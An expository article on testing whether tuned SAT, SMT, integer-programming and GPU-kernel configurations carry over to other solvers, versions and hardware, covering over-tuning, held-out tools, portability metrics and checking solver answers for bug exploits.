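# Testing tuned solver settings, heuristics and encodings on other solvers, versions and hardware

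## Why a tuned result may belong to one tool

Algorithm configuration, or tuning, is the search for the option values that make a program work best on a given kind of problem. The program is often a solver, which takes a formally stated problem, called an instance, and searches for an answer. Engineers use solvers to check chip designs, verify software, draw up timetables and route vehicles. Many solvers have dozens or hundreds of adjustable options, and a configuration is one complete choice of values for them. People usually tune on one build of the solver (one compiled version, with its source revision, compiler and libraries) and one kind of machine, then keep the configuration that scored best. They need a separate test to find out whether the gain holds on a different solver, version or machine.

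Automatic tuning can make a solver much faster. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (Schede, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) cites the solver SPEAR, whose mean running time on a set of software-verification problems fell from 787.1 seconds to 1.5 after tuning. That speed-up of more than 500 times was the best case; a more recent example in the survey went from 116 seconds to 6.3. A gain of that size may show that the idea behind a setting is good, or only that the setting suits the build that was tuned.

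### Solvers and what there is to tune

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers look for true-or-false values of variables that make every formula in a set true at once. *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) gives a tiny instance with no such values: "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂", "not x₁ or not x₂". Every choice of values for x₁ and x₂ makes one of the four formulas false.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept richer statements, about whole numbers, arrays or the fixed-width binary numbers that processors use. An SMT solver can prove, for example, that no whole numbers x and y satisfy x > 3, y > 0 and x + y < 2 together. Program verification and automatic test generation depend on SMT solvers.

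Integer programming means finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as total cost, under linear constraints, where some or all variables must be whole numbers. A firm deciding which warehouses to open has this kind of problem, since it cannot open half a warehouse. *The Algorithm Configuration Problem* (D'Ambrosio, Frangioni and Liberti, 2024) points out that instances can be hard for opposite reasons, having either so few feasible solutions that it is hard to find any or so many of nearly equal value that it is hard to find the best one.

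*ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2009) reports that version 10 of CPLEX, a commercial integer-programming solver, has about 80 options that affect its search. Many options control heuristics, rules that guide the search without guaranteeing a good choice. For instance, one option in the SAT solver Glucose sets how often the solver gives a variable a random value instead of following its heuristic.

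The encoding, one of several equivalent ways to write the same problem, can also be tuned. For example, "at most one of these 100 variables is true" can be written as 4,950 short formulas, one for each pair of variables, or as far fewer formulas with some helper variables. The two versions can take very different times to solve.

### The tuning loop

A tuner, whether a person or a program, proposes a configuration, runs the solver with it on a set of training instances under a time limit, scores the results, and keeps the configuration if it beats the best so far. The tuner repeats this until the budget runs out. Heuristics and encodings are tuned the same way, except that each proposal is a new rule or a new way of writing the problem. Hutter and colleagues describe a manual version that starts from some configuration, changes one value at a time, and stops when no single change helps. Their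 program ParamILS automates this and searches more widely. Nobody can try every configuration. The SAT solver Riss, for example, has 214 options, which give about 10⁸⁶ configurations even when the numerical options are limited to a few values each.

Recently, AI agents have taken over proposing solver settings. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), coding agents read the documentation, source code and past results of the SMT solver cvc5 and suggested changes to its options. A fixed program measured the results and selected which changes to keep. The agents made 4,545 proposals over about nine weeks, all for one build of cvc5.

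Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, write the aim of the loop as

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} c(\theta, \pi)$$

Here Θ is the set of possible configurations, Π is the set of instances, and c(θ, π) is the cost of running the solver with configuration θ on instance π. The goal is to find the configuration with the lowest total cost over the instances.

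When solvers are tuned for running time, the usual score is PAR10, the average time with each timed-out run counted as ten times the limit. Suppose the limit is 300 seconds and the default configuration solves four instances in 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds but times out on a fifth. Its PAR10 is (10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 3,000) / 5 = 620. If a tuned configuration takes the same times on the first four and solves the fifth in 290 seconds, its PAR10 is 78. This nearly eightfold improvement comes entirely from one run that finished 10 seconds before the limit. On a machine 5% slower, that run would need about 305 seconds and time out, and the tuned configuration's PAR10 would be 621.

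So the cost depends on more than θ and π. Write b for the build, h for the machine and s for the random seed, the number that fixes a solver's random choices. What the loop finds is then

$$\hat{\theta}(b_0, h_0, s_0) \in \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} c(\theta, \pi;\, b_0, h_0, s_0)$$

with the subscript 0 marking the values that happened to be in force during tuning. Any of them can change which configuration wins.

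Of seed, build and machine, the literature regularly treats only the seed as a variable. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration*, make the seed an explicit argument of the cost function and define performance as an average over instances and seeds. ParamILS logs the configuration, instance, seed, time limit and observed cost of every run. It does not log the build or machine, because they never vary. Similarly, in the neighbouring field of performance prediction, *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems* (2017) describes existing techniques as usually assuming fixed hardware and library versions. When Wang and colleagues moved their campaign to new machines partway through, they measured their configurations again and did not reuse the old scores.

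### Over-tuning

A search that keeps the best of many scores partly selects for luck. Hutter and colleagues explain that a configuration's score on the training instances is a biased estimate of its true performance, because the search used the same runs to choose the configuration and to score it. Liu and colleagues prove bounds on the gap between training score and true performance, and for a finite set of candidates these bounds widen as the set grows.

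The result is over-tuning, in which performance improves on the conditions used for tuning but not on the conditions one cares about. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines a measure of this for the settings of machine-learning algorithms. It takes the true error of the configuration finally kept, subtracts the lowest true error among all configurations that ranked first at some point during tuning, and divides the difference by the largest improvement any of them made on the default. If the default has an error of 20%, the best of these configurations 15% and the one kept 16%, then over-tuning has lost (16 − 15) / (20 − 15), or a fifth, of the available gain. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the default. In the paper's reanalysis of published tuning runs, excluding those in which tuning barely improved on the default,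 about 60% had no over-tuning and about 10% had a value above 1.

Whether a solver's gains from tuning carry over to new instances depends heavily on the instances. Eggensperger and colleagues ran many configurations of the SAT solver Clasp on problems about placing rooks on a chessboard, and the configurations ranked almost identically on training and new instances (a rank correlation of 0.99). They also ran another SAT solver, Lingeling, on a mixed set of industrial problems in which the test instances were the hardest ones. There the correlation among tuned configurations was only 0.15, and the training gains did not carry over.

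Most writers, including Liu and colleagues, define over-tuning only by performance on new instances. Eggensperger and colleagues also include over-tuning to the experiment's resource limits or to bugs in the solver. Their wider definition is the useful one here because a bug belongs to a particular build, and no choice of instances will remove it.

### General improvement, specialisation and exploit

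Suppose an engineer tunes a SAT solver on one server and its PAR10 halves. At least three quite different things could have happened.

The winning setting might be a better rule for choosing the next variable, one that halves the number of possibilities the solver has to explore. Running times still drop by about half when the engineer moves to another machine and then to next year's version, and when a colleague builds the rule into a different SAT solver, so the improvement is general.

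A tuned setting might limit how many derived formulas the solver keeps in memory, so that they just fit into the server's fast cache. Every answer is right and the gain appears on every rerun, but it disappears on a processor with a smaller cache. This is a specialisation, a correct and repeatable gain that depends on real properties of one tool.

The setting might also move most of the work into a second process whose time the measuring script does not count. The recorded time would then halve, but the engineer would wait as long as before. This is an exploit, which means that a bug, tolerance or measurement flaw raises the score without the intended result.

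Some real cases are close to the boundary. cvc5 can run several strategies in separate worker processes, and Wang and colleagues found from the source code that a worker can get stuck while passing a long solution to the main process. For one class of problems, the tuned configuration turns this arrangement off. It returned checked solutions to 94 problems that the official cvc5 entry had not solved in time. On the 79 of these with long output, the official entry always reached its 1,200-second limit, while the tuned configuration took a median of 0.9 seconds. The two ran on different machines and builds, so the explanation is strong but not proven. If it is right, the gain is a specialisation, because the answers are correct and the time saved is real, but the configuration is specialised to a defect. Once the developers fix that defect, the default settings should recover much of the difference.

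### Held-out instances and held-out tools

The standard safeguard against over-tuning is a test set of instances (and preferably seeds) that were not used in tuning. This guards against luck and unrepresentative training problems, but it does not separate the engineer's three cases, because the test instances run on the same build and server as the training instances. The better rule, the cache, and the script that fails to count the second process each improve the measured results on both sets, so all three configurations pass.

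The 94 problems that only the tuned cvc5 solved were all test problems, so the gain held on new instances even though it came from how one build passed messages. When Eggensperger and colleagues tuned a version of Glucose with a bug, configurations that exploited the bug to give wrong answers also scored better on unseen instances until someone checked the answers.

A formula from Liu and colleagues shows why a larger test set is no cure. For N runs of one configuration, spread evenly over K instances, the variance of the estimated performance is

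$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K}$$

where σ²_W is the variation between runs on the same instance and σ²_A the variation between instances. More runs shrink the first term and more instances the second. There is no term for tools. Adding one by the same logic, for an experiment on M tools with variation σ²_T between them, gives σ²_T / M. (Nobody draws solvers at random from a population, so this is only a rough picture.) Ordinary tuning has M = 1, and the extra term stays at full size whether the test set has fifty instances or fifty thousand.

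Reducing the risk that a tuned result holds for only one tool requires a held-out tool, meaning a solver, version, machine or simulator that had no influence on the tuning. The tool that guided the tuning is called the tuning tool. Testing on held-out instances shows whether a configuration works on unseen problems, while testing on a held-out tool shows whether it works beyond the tuning tool, and a configuration can pass either test and fail the other.

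### What tuning is for

How much the second question matters depends on what one wants from tuning, and here the literature divides.

Eggensperger and colleagues say that optimised configurations are always specialised to the instances and the cost measure at hand, and that a single configuration good for every instance may not exist. D'Ambrosio and colleagues go further and expect that where instances differ widely, choosing a configuration for each one will often beat choosing one for all. Wang and colleagues name specialisation as their goal. Specialisation is hard to argue against for someone with one solver and a steady supply of similar problems, because that person loses nothing if the setting is useless elsewhere.

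But this position covers only instances and cost measures that the user chose on purpose. Tuning usually adapts to a machine or a bug by accident, and Eggensperger and colleagues list both among the pitfalls. They advise anyone whose solver may be sensitive to hardware to compare configurations on the production system as well as on the one used for tuning.

Hooker argues that a race between finished programs shows which is faster but not why, because the programs differ in too many ways. He would rather change one thing at a time in a simple program and test what a theory predicts. In work on SAT, he and a colleague tested two explanations of why some rules for choosing the next variable beat others. The first was that good rules lead to subproblems more likely to have a solution, and experiments refuted it. The second was that good rules simplify the subproblems most, and its predictions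 held up. For such questions he counts search steps instead of seconds, so the machine's speed doesn't affect the measurement. Tuning is also no longer a question of fairness, because settings become another factor to vary. Seventeen years later, Csébfalvi and Csébfalvi (2012), in *Fair Comparison of Population-based Heuristic Approaches*, judged that the problem of fair comparison was essentially unchanged since Hooker's work.

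One objection is that users care about how many seconds a solver takes. Hooker replies that one can measure the time per step separately and combine it with the number of steps, and he accepts benchmark races in product development. The disagreement is therefore smaller than his tone suggests, because a company tuning its own installation is doing development, unlike a researcher who claims that a heuristic is better.

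After tuning, Wang and colleagues ran small controlled experiments to find out why their settings helped. On nonlinear integer problems, cvc5's default schedule could give its first strategy 420 seconds, although the whole run had only 24. They picked 20 problems that the tuned configuration could solve, and the default solved 1 of them. When they shortened the schedule to 24 seconds and changed nothing else, it solved 8. The same change didn't help on 20 linear problems, where the obstacle was a clash between two options. Because the problems were hand-picked, the counts are weak evidence of how common either obstacle is. But the results do support the prediction that another solver whose schedule already fits into 24 seconds would gain nothing from this change.

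## Choosing what to hold out and what to measure

Which tool to hold out depends on the claim. To show that a tuned solver is faster on a firm's production machine, an engineer has to run it on that machine with the build the firm will use there, and results from a rival solver are irrelevant. If the claim is that a new rule for choosing the next variable is better, the engineer needs to test it in other solvers that can apply the rule, and the particular machine hardly matters.

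*A Few Fit Most* (Hochgraf and Pai, 2025) studies kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), and distinguishes the input, the device and the rest of the environment. A test has to vary whichever of these the claim generalises over. For example, the default settings for the matrix-multiplication kernel in the CLBlast library come from tuning on two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. On a phone GPU, the kernel with these settings reached less than 15% of the best performance for some other matrix sizes. A developer who cares only about that phone can find this problem by testing other matrix sizes on it.

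### The conditions, from near to far

The table lists conditions one can hold out, roughly in order of their distance from the tuning run.

| Held-out condition | What it leaves unchanged | Dependence it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Instances, build, machine | Lucky random choices during the search |
| Equivalent input (variables renamed, constraints reordered) | The problem itself, build, machine | Reliance on the names or order in one input file |
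| Another machine of the same type | Build, processor model, inputs | Background load, a slow disk or some other peculiarity of one machine |
| Another processor | Source revision, inputs, and if possible the compiled program | Cache size, memory speed, number of cores |
| Another version of the same solver | Machine, inputs, most of the code | Bugs, defaults and interactions between options that developers have since changed |
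| Another solver | Machine, the problem, the idea behind the heuristic or encoding | Details of one implementation |
| Another simulator | The simulated task and the settings under test | Approximations, tolerances and bugs in one simulator |

The order is only rough, because a minor release may change less than a new processor does. The last row applies only when a simulator produced the scores. Each row tests a separate change, so testing on a new processor doesn't show whether a result holds on a new version.

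A result is easiest to interpret when only one row changes at a time. *Bringing Auto-tuning to HIP* (Lurati, Heldens and colleagues, 2024) compared two AMD and two Nvidia GPUs. The two AMD cards ran different versions of AMD's GPU software (6.0.2 and 5.2.3) with different compilers, so a difference between the cards could come from the hardware or from the build. Changing several things at once is still a reasonable way to start if the claim covers them all, because a gain that remains has held up under the whole combination. If the gain disappears, testing the nearer rows helps to locate the cause.

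### Retained gain and portability fraction

Suppose the default configuration takes 100 seconds on the tuning tool and the tuned configuration takes 50. On the held-out tool, the default takes 120 seconds and the same tuned configuration takes 100. Tuning separately on the held-out tool then produces a configuration that takes 60 seconds.

Retained gain compares the two speed-ups over the default. Write D for the default's time and T for the tuned configuration's time, with subscript 0 for the tuning tool and H for the held-out tool:

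$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\ln(D_H/T_H)}{\ln(D_0/T_0)} = \frac{\ln(120/100)}{\ln(100/50)} = \frac{0.182}{0.693} \approx 0.26$$

Retained gain uses logarithms because speed-ups multiply. If a configuration is four times as fast as the default on the tuning tool (two doublings) and twice as fast on the held-out tool (one doubling), its retained gain is 0.5. A value of 1 means the whole speed-up carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative value means the tuned configuration is slower than the default on the held-out tool.

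The portability fraction ignores the default and compares the transferred configuration with the best one that tuning found on the held-out tool, whose time is B:

$$\text{portability fraction} = \frac{B_H}{T_H} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.60$$

Researchers who tune GPU code routinely use this measure. Lurati and colleagues divide a configuration's performance on a device, measured as work done per second, by the highest performance of any configuration on that device. Hochgraf and Pai use the inverse, a slowdown, which would be 1.67 in the example.

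Researchers can use retained gain to judge how much of the claimed improvement exists outside the tuning tool. Users can use the portability fraction to see how much speed they lose by copying the configuration instead of tuning again. In the example, the copied configuration has a fraction of 0.60, but the default already has 60/120 = 0.50, so copying recovers little of the speedup available from tuning again.

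Measurements by Lurati and colleagues show that a configuration's portability fraction can be a poor guide to how much faster it runs than the median configuration. For a radio-astronomy kernel on one Nvidia card, the median configuration reached 94% of the best performance, so almost any transferred configuration would have a high portability fraction, even if tuning had achieved nothing. For an image-filtering kernel on one of the AMD cards, the median reached only 3%. A transferred configuration with a fraction of 0.30 would look poor but run nearly ten times as fast as the median.

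Retained gain is unstable when the original gain is small. If tuning cut the time from 100 seconds to 98 in the original setting and from 100 to 97 in the held-out one, retained gain is 1.5, but the differences may be just timing noise. Reports should therefore always include the raw times with retained gain.

The portability fraction depends on knowing the best configuration, which a search may miss. Hochgraf and Pai count over a million possible configurations on some devices and timed between about 1,200 and 1,350 on each, so their best is only the best in a sample. If a longer search in the example found a configuration that takes 50 seconds, the fraction would drop from 0.60 to 0.50 even though the transferred configuration had not changed. *Towards a Benchmarking Suite for Kernel Tuners* (2023) avoids this problem for four of its seven kernels by timing every valid configuration on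 four Nvidia GPUs. The best setting for one GPU kept between 58.5% and 99.9% of the best performance on another.

Tuned settings can transfer better in one direction than in the other, so a test from A to B does not replace a test from B to A. In *A Benchmark Set of Highly-efficient CUDA and OpenCL Kernels* (2019), code tuned on a newer Nvidia card reached 84% of the best performance on an older one, while code tuned on the older card reached 70% on the newer.

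Measuring against the hardware's theoretical peak would avoid the extra tuning. *A Metric for Performance Portability* (2016) allows performance to be measured as a share of either the best observed performance or the peak. A SAT solver has no such peak, since nobody knows the least time in which a hard instance could be solved. Even on GPUs the peak can mislead. The radio-astronomy kernel of Lurati and colleagues reached 582 gigabytes per second on a card whose memory can deliver 224, because a large cache supplied much of the data.

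For several held-out tools, the 2016 metric takes the harmonic mean of the fractions, which gives weak results more weight than an ordinary average does:

$$\frac{|H|}{\sum_{i \in H} 1/e_i}$$

Here H is the set of tools, |H| is the number of tools and eᵢ is the fraction on tool i. Fractions of 0.9 and 0.3 have an arithmetic mean of 0.60 but a harmonic mean of 0.45. If the program fails on any tool, the score is 0. Hochgraf and Pai take the geometric mean of their slowdowns, which in this example corresponds to a fraction of 0.52. With three or four held-out tools, it is better to report every value, because the choice of mean can change which configuration looks best.

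All of these numbers should be computed from correct runs only. *A Study of Performance Portability in Plasma Physics Simulations* (2024) adopts a definition of performance as a property of a program's correct execution.

Both measures also assume that the configuration is not retuned when it is moved. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI models improve an agent harness, the prompts, tools and control code through which a language model works on a task. To check that the improvement didn't depend on one language model, they replaced the model inside the harness and ran the improvement process again. With one replacement, the score rose from 13.9 to 27.9 or 29.2, depending on which AI did the improving. They take this as evidence that the harnesses contain generally useful structures. Repeating the tuning with a new model, however, shows that the tuning method works with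 that model. The resulting score can serve as the best-known result in a portability fraction, but it doesn't show how the first harness would have done with the new model.

### Controls

The default has to run on every tool alongside the tuned configuration. Without the default's 120 seconds in the example, we would know only that the tuned configuration takes 50 seconds in one place and 100 in another, which could mean that the gain was lost or just that the second machine is slower.

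Competing methods need equal tuning effort. Eggensperger and colleagues advise tuning every algorithm in a comparison, since otherwise one may win only because it was tuned more. The portability fraction also depends on tuning effort, because a quick search on the held-out tool finds a weak "best" configuration and makes the transferred one look better than it is.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra attempts can explain the whole apparent gain from revising an agent's harness. AI agents attempted 89 programming and system-administration tasks, with tests to check whether each attempt had succeeded. The original harness solved 67.6% of the tasks in a single attempt. A process that revised the harness over five rounds solved 79.0% in at least one round, an apparent gain of 11 points. But the original harness solved 82.0%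 when given five independent attempts, and 87.1% when given five successive attempts, each informed by the last.

Time limits should be scaled to each machine's speed. If the default configuration takes 1.2 times as long on the held-out machine, a limit of 300 seconds is stricter there than it was during tuning, and 360 seconds would be comparable. Running the default on a few spare instances gives an estimate of this ratio. Eggensperger and colleagues suggest choosing tuning limits under which the default solves roughly 75% or more of the training instances, and the same check is useful on a new machine. They also found that some solvers round a limit down to a whole number of seconds, even to zero, which can spoil a short scaled limit. However, if the claim is about a production system that stops every run after 300 seconds, the test should use that same limit.

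The record of each run should include the source revision, compiler, libraries, operating system, processor and exact command. Even the command can affect running time. While developing a tuner, Eggensperger and colleagues gave the solver UBCSAT the full path of an instance file in one set of runs and a shortened path in another. Running times differed by up to 20%, although the number of search steps was the same. UBCSAT stored the command in its working memory, so a longer file name shifted the solver's data and changed how well it used the cache. A single script that starts the solver in the same way for every configuration prevents these differences.

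Finally, evaluators need to set the pass rule before anyone sees the held-out results, because someone who chooses the rule afterwards can choose the outcome. The worked example passes under "faster than the default on the held-out tool" but fails under "keeps at least half of the gain". A usable rule specifies the instances, the number of seeds, the treatment of timed-out runs, the smallest acceptable retained gain and the largest acceptable slowdown on any one tool.

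### Carrying options to another solver

A configuration usually moves to another machine unchanged, but another solver has its own options, so someone has to translate the settings. Eggensperger and colleagues provide a wrapper, a script between the tuner and the solver, in which the user writes a function that turns the tuner's values into a command for that solver. They have used it with 20 programs. The wrapper handles the command syntax, but each program still receives values for its own options. Moving a setting between solvers also requires that it mean the same thing in both.

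The first step is to describe the setting without the solver's vocabulary. For example, many SAT solvers occasionally restart, which means they abandon their current choices, keep what they have learnt, and begin the search again. Suppose tuning changed one solver's restart interval from 200 dead ends to 50. A second solver may have the same option under another name, or it may lengthen the interval as the search goes on. The engineer sets the nearest equivalent and counts the restarts in both solvers to confirm that the setting took effect.

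As part of the pass rule, the engineer should also decide before running the test whether to carry over a setting's absolute value or its value relative to the default. The finding could be "restart every 50 dead ends" or "restart four times as often as the default". If the second solver already restarts every 50 dead ends by default, the first version changes nothing, so the run wouldn't test the finding. The second version would set the interval to 12 or 13.

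If the second solver has no such option, a programmer can sometimes add the rule to its source code. The fair comparison is then between the modified solver with the rule on and the same solver with it off. Comparing against the original solver would mix the rule's effect with any side effects of the new code.

Often only part of a configuration has an equivalent in the second solver. Suppose tuning changed ten options and the second solver has counterparts for three. The engineer transfers those three, leaves the second solver's other options at their defaults, and then runs the three alone on the tuning tool. If they cut the time there from 100 seconds to 70, and the held-out times are again 120 and 100, then the retained gain of the transferred part is ln(120/100) / ln(100/70) = 0.51. Dividing by the gain of the full configuration would give 0.26, which is misleadingly low because that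 gain includes the effect of seven options that were never transferred.

Some settings have no fair translation. The cvc5 setting that turns off worker processes has no counterpart in a solver without them. A tool's limits can also rule out a fair translation. Lurati and colleagues note that OpenCL, an older way to program AMD cards, allowed at most 256 parallel threads per block, whereas the newer HIP allows 1,024. On one AMD card, the five fastest configurations for a kernel called Hotspot all used 512 or 1,024 threads per block. Cutting them to 256 would produce different configurations, and their results would be weak evidence of how the originals perform.

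Some options change what counts as a solution, such as how far from the optimum an answer may be. Eggensperger and colleagues advise never tuning them. In a transfer test, the options need the same value on both solvers, because a looser tolerance on one makes the problem easier for that solver.

If an option cannot be translated to another solver, the results should list it as "not testable on this solver". The 2016 metric would score the missing platform 0, which suits a firm whose program must run everywhere but not a claim about a heuristic, because a solver that cannot apply the rule provides no evidence for or against it. Encodings cause less trouble because most SAT solvers read the same file format, so no translation is needed.

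### How a held-out tool wears out

A held-out tool stops being held out once its results influence the tuning. Suppose the default configuration takes 100 seconds on each of tools A, B and C, and three other configurations each take 50 seconds on A, the tool used for tuning.

| Configuration | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 50 s | 90 s | 85 s |
| Q | 50 s | 80 s | 80 s |
| R | 50 s | 60 s | 90 s |

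An engineer who tries all three on B will choose R and may report its retained gain there, 0.74. On C, R has a retained gain of 0.15, the lowest of the three. Choosing by B favours whatever suits B, even when all the timings are exact. Picking the winner among noisy scores adds a further bias.

B can influence the tuning even if the engineer never sees the times and bases every proposed configuration on runs on A. Suppose B returns only "pass" or "fail", and after each failure the engineer adjusts the configuration and tries again. Ten such answers can steer the search towards any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different final configurations.

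Selection and final testing should use different tools. Researchers can use the selection tool as often as they like to choose among candidates or decide when to stop tuning. They should run the final test tool only once, to compare the one remaining configuration with the default. Eggensperger and colleagues apply the same rule to instances. When several tuning runs produce several candidates, the winner is chosen on the training instances, and only that winner is evaluated on the test set.

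Wang, Zhu and colleagues split their tasks this way, using 45 to revise the harness, 10 to choose among the revisions and 34 for the final test. Across three language models, the average gain on the 34 test tasks was zero, with changes of +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points. When they revised and tested on the same tasks, the single-attempt score had risen by 2.1 points. They conclude that the process overfits severely. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but the test was small. With 34 tasks and two runs each, one extra success raises a model's score by about 1.5 points.

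Huang and colleagues let the improving AI consult 160 tasks and kept another 448 to use only after they froze the harness. For all nine AIs, the best score so far on the first set, averaged over the process, was 0.3 to 7.8 points higher than the frozen harness's score on the second. Wear would produce such a gap, but so would a somewhat harder second set or a last revision that was worse than an earlier one, and the scores alone can't separate these causes. Running the starting harness on both sets would show how much of the gap comes from a difference in difficulty between them.

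If a configuration fails on the final test tool and the engineer then revises it, that tool becomes a selection tool, and the next attempt needs an unused one. Unused tools are hard to find when a problem has only a few independent solvers. Other versions and machines are easier to get, so it makes sense to use those for selection and to save for the final test whichever tool covered by the claim is least like the tuning tool. Even an unused tool may share a flaw with the tuning tool, and restricting access to it can't prevent that.

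## Checking the answers before comparing speeds

Eggensperger and colleagues found that, at least for hard combinatorial problems, bugs that make a solver return wrong answers often shorten its running time. For example, to report that an instance has no solution, a SAT solver must rule out every combination of values, and a bug that wrongly discards some of them leaves less to search. A tuner that measures only running time therefore tends to find settings that trigger such bugs.

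Suppose the time limit is 300 seconds and the default configuration solves nine of ten instances in 20 seconds each but times out on the tenth. Its PAR10 is 318. A faulty configuration takes just as long on the nine, then wrongly reports after 2 seconds that the tenth has no solution. Its PAR10 is 18.2, an apparent speed-up of more than 17 times. If the scoring script counts the wrong answer as a timeout, both configurations score 318.

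Crashes can distort tuning in the same way. Eggensperger and colleagues have seen solvers, including commercial ones, crash, ignore their time limits or report negative running times. A tuner that counts a crash as a finished run will usually settle on a configuration that crashes quickly. The script that starts the solver should therefore measure the running time instead of relying on the solver's figure, and give crashes the worst possible score.

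### The Glucose case

In 2012, Eggensperger and colleagues tuned Glucose for speed on industrial instances from the SAT Challenge, a competition between solvers. They quickly found a configuration that seemed to improve on the state of the art for these instances. When they checked it with Glucose's developers, they learnt that it triggered a bug that made Glucose report some satisfiable instances as unsatisfiable.

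They later reconstructed the case with Glucose 2.1 and SMAC, a tuner that uses past runs to predict which configurations are worth trying. They ran SMAC 12 times without checking Glucose's answers. They then computed two scores on test instances for the best configuration at each point in the tuning. For the unchecked score, they accepted every answer as correct. For the checked score, they gave 3,000, the worst possible PAR10, to any configuration with at least one wrong answer. After 300 to 3,000 seconds of tuning, SMAC found configurations that improved the unchecked score but raised the checked score to 3,000. Both scores came from the same 12 runs, so only the checking can explain the difference.

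Giving a solver the worst score for a single wrong answer is consistent with SAT competitions, which disqualify such solvers. It also suits verification, where "no solution" often means that a design has no fault of the kind the engineer is looking for, so one false "no solution" can let a faulty chip through.

Glucose's developers fixed the bug after they heard of it. For other solvers, Eggensperger and colleagues recommend using a program such as SpyBug to search for faulty option combinations before tuning, and then repairing or excluding them. Since nobody can search all the combinations, they also recommend checking the solver's answers throughout the tuning.

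### Solutions and proofs

When a solver reports a solution, a short program can substitute the values into the instance and confirm that every formula is true. This check takes one pass through the file, even if the search took hours, and it proves the solution correct even if the solver has bugs.

Substitution can't test a claim that no solution exists, so on its own it would have missed the Glucose bug. One remedy is to keep every solution that has passed the check. If the default configuration once found a valid solution to an instance, a later report of "unsatisfiable" must be wrong. But the largest gains from tuning often come from instances that the default never solved, which may have no stored solution.

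Many SAT solvers can write out a proof of unsatisfiability, a list of derived formulas that ends in a contradiction. A separate program checks each step. Hooker's four formulas make a small example:

1. x₁ or x₂
2. x₁ or not x₂
3. not x₁ or x₂
4. not x₁ or not x₂

The proof's first step is the derived formula "x₁". To test it, the checker assumes that x₁ is false. Formula 1 then requires x₂ to be true and formula 2 requires it to be false, so x₁ must be true. But then formula 3 requires x₂ to be true and formula 4 requires it to be false. No values satisfy all the formulas, so the checker accepts the proof. The checker can be far simpler than the solver because it can test "x₁" without using the solver's reasons for deriving it.

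Proofs for hard instances can fill many gigabytes, and checking one may take as long as solving the instance. Tuners may have to check solutions on every run but produce proofs only for the configurations that reach the final comparison. Some solvers also switch off certain techniques when they write proofs, so the proof comes from a different search than the one that produced the fast time.

Neither check shows that the instance represents the problem the user has in mind, which matters when the engineer has tuned the encoding. Suppose a compact encoding of "at most one of these variables is true" mistakenly prevents the last variable from being true. The solver may then correctly prove that the faulty instance has no solution. The engineer can catch encodings that allow invalid solutions by translating solutions back into the original problem, and encodings that forbid valid ones by listing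 every solution of a small case. With four variables, exactly five of the 16 combinations should be possible: all false, or only one of the four true.

The checking script also needs to be tested. Eggensperger and colleagues describe a published comparison of two tuners in which a typo in one script made it count every solved unsatisfiable instance as a timeout. About half of the instances were unsatisfiable, so one tuner was using badly wrong scores. Running the script on a few known satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers, including deliberately wrong ones, would expose such a mistake.

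### Tolerances in integer programming

Most integer-programming solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they have to accept small violations of the constraints. The largest violation a solver accepts is called the feasibility tolerance, and it is commonly 10⁻⁶. These violations are usually harmless, but they can change the answer.

Suppose a firm has to ship at least one pallet and can do so only if it opens a warehouse, which costs 1,000. Let x be the number of pallets, and let y be 1 if the warehouse opens and 0 if it stays closed. The warehouse can handle 2,000,000 pallets:

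$$\min\ 1000y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le 2{,}000{,}000\,y,\quad x \ge 1,\quad x \text{ whole},\quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The firm has to open the warehouse, so the lowest cost is 1,000. The false solution x = 1, y = 0 ships a pallet from a closed warehouse. It violates the capacity constraint by 1, and the solver rejects it.

Now divide that constraint by 2,000,000, which doesn't change its meaning:

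$$\frac{x}{2{,}000{,}000} \le y$$

The same false solution now violates the constraint by only 0.0000005. This is within the tolerance, so a solver that applies the tolerance to this version may accept the solution and report a cost of 0. An engineer who compares the two encodings by speed or cost could choose the second because of its wrong answer. Many solvers rescale constraints internally, so the same file may produce the error in one solver but not in another.

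Checking the solution in exact arithmetic, with whole numbers and fractions, exposes the error, because substituting x = 1 and y = 0 into either version gives a false statement. But an exact check of every reported number is too strict for problems with continuous variables. For example, a reported value of z = 0.333333 fails an exact check of the constraint 3z = 1, even though it is just 1/3 rounded. A better check fixes the whole-number variables at their reported values and looks for exact values of the others that satisfy the constraints.

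This certifies that a solution satisfies the constraints, but not that it is optimal. To prove optimality, either the solver must supply a proof that rules out every lower objective value, or an exact solver must repeat the search. The proof in the example is short. If y = 0, then x can't exceed 0, which contradicts x ≥ 1. Larger problems may need millions of such cases, and exact arithmetic makes each one slower to process.

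### Comparing verdicts between solvers

If there is no proof to check, running another solver on the same instances can expose wrong answers. If one solver reports "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable", one of them is wrong, and substituting the claimed solution into the instance may show which. In a minimisation problem, a solver's claimed optimum is wrong if the other solver finds a solution that has a lower objective value and passes a check against the constraints.

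Agreement between solvers is weaker evidence because they can share code, and therefore bugs. Glucose and many other solvers, for example, descend from an older solver called MiniSat. Two solvers given the same faulty encoding will also agree on the wrong answer. A second solver may also time out on the hard instances that the tuned configuration reportedly solved, which leaves the most valuable results unconfirmed.

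SMT solvers often produce proofs for only some kinds of problem, so comparing answers may be the main check on their "unsatisfiable" results. Their claimed solutions also need checking, since the cvc5 campaign of Wang, Zheng and colleagues produced some wrong ones.

### GPU code written by language models

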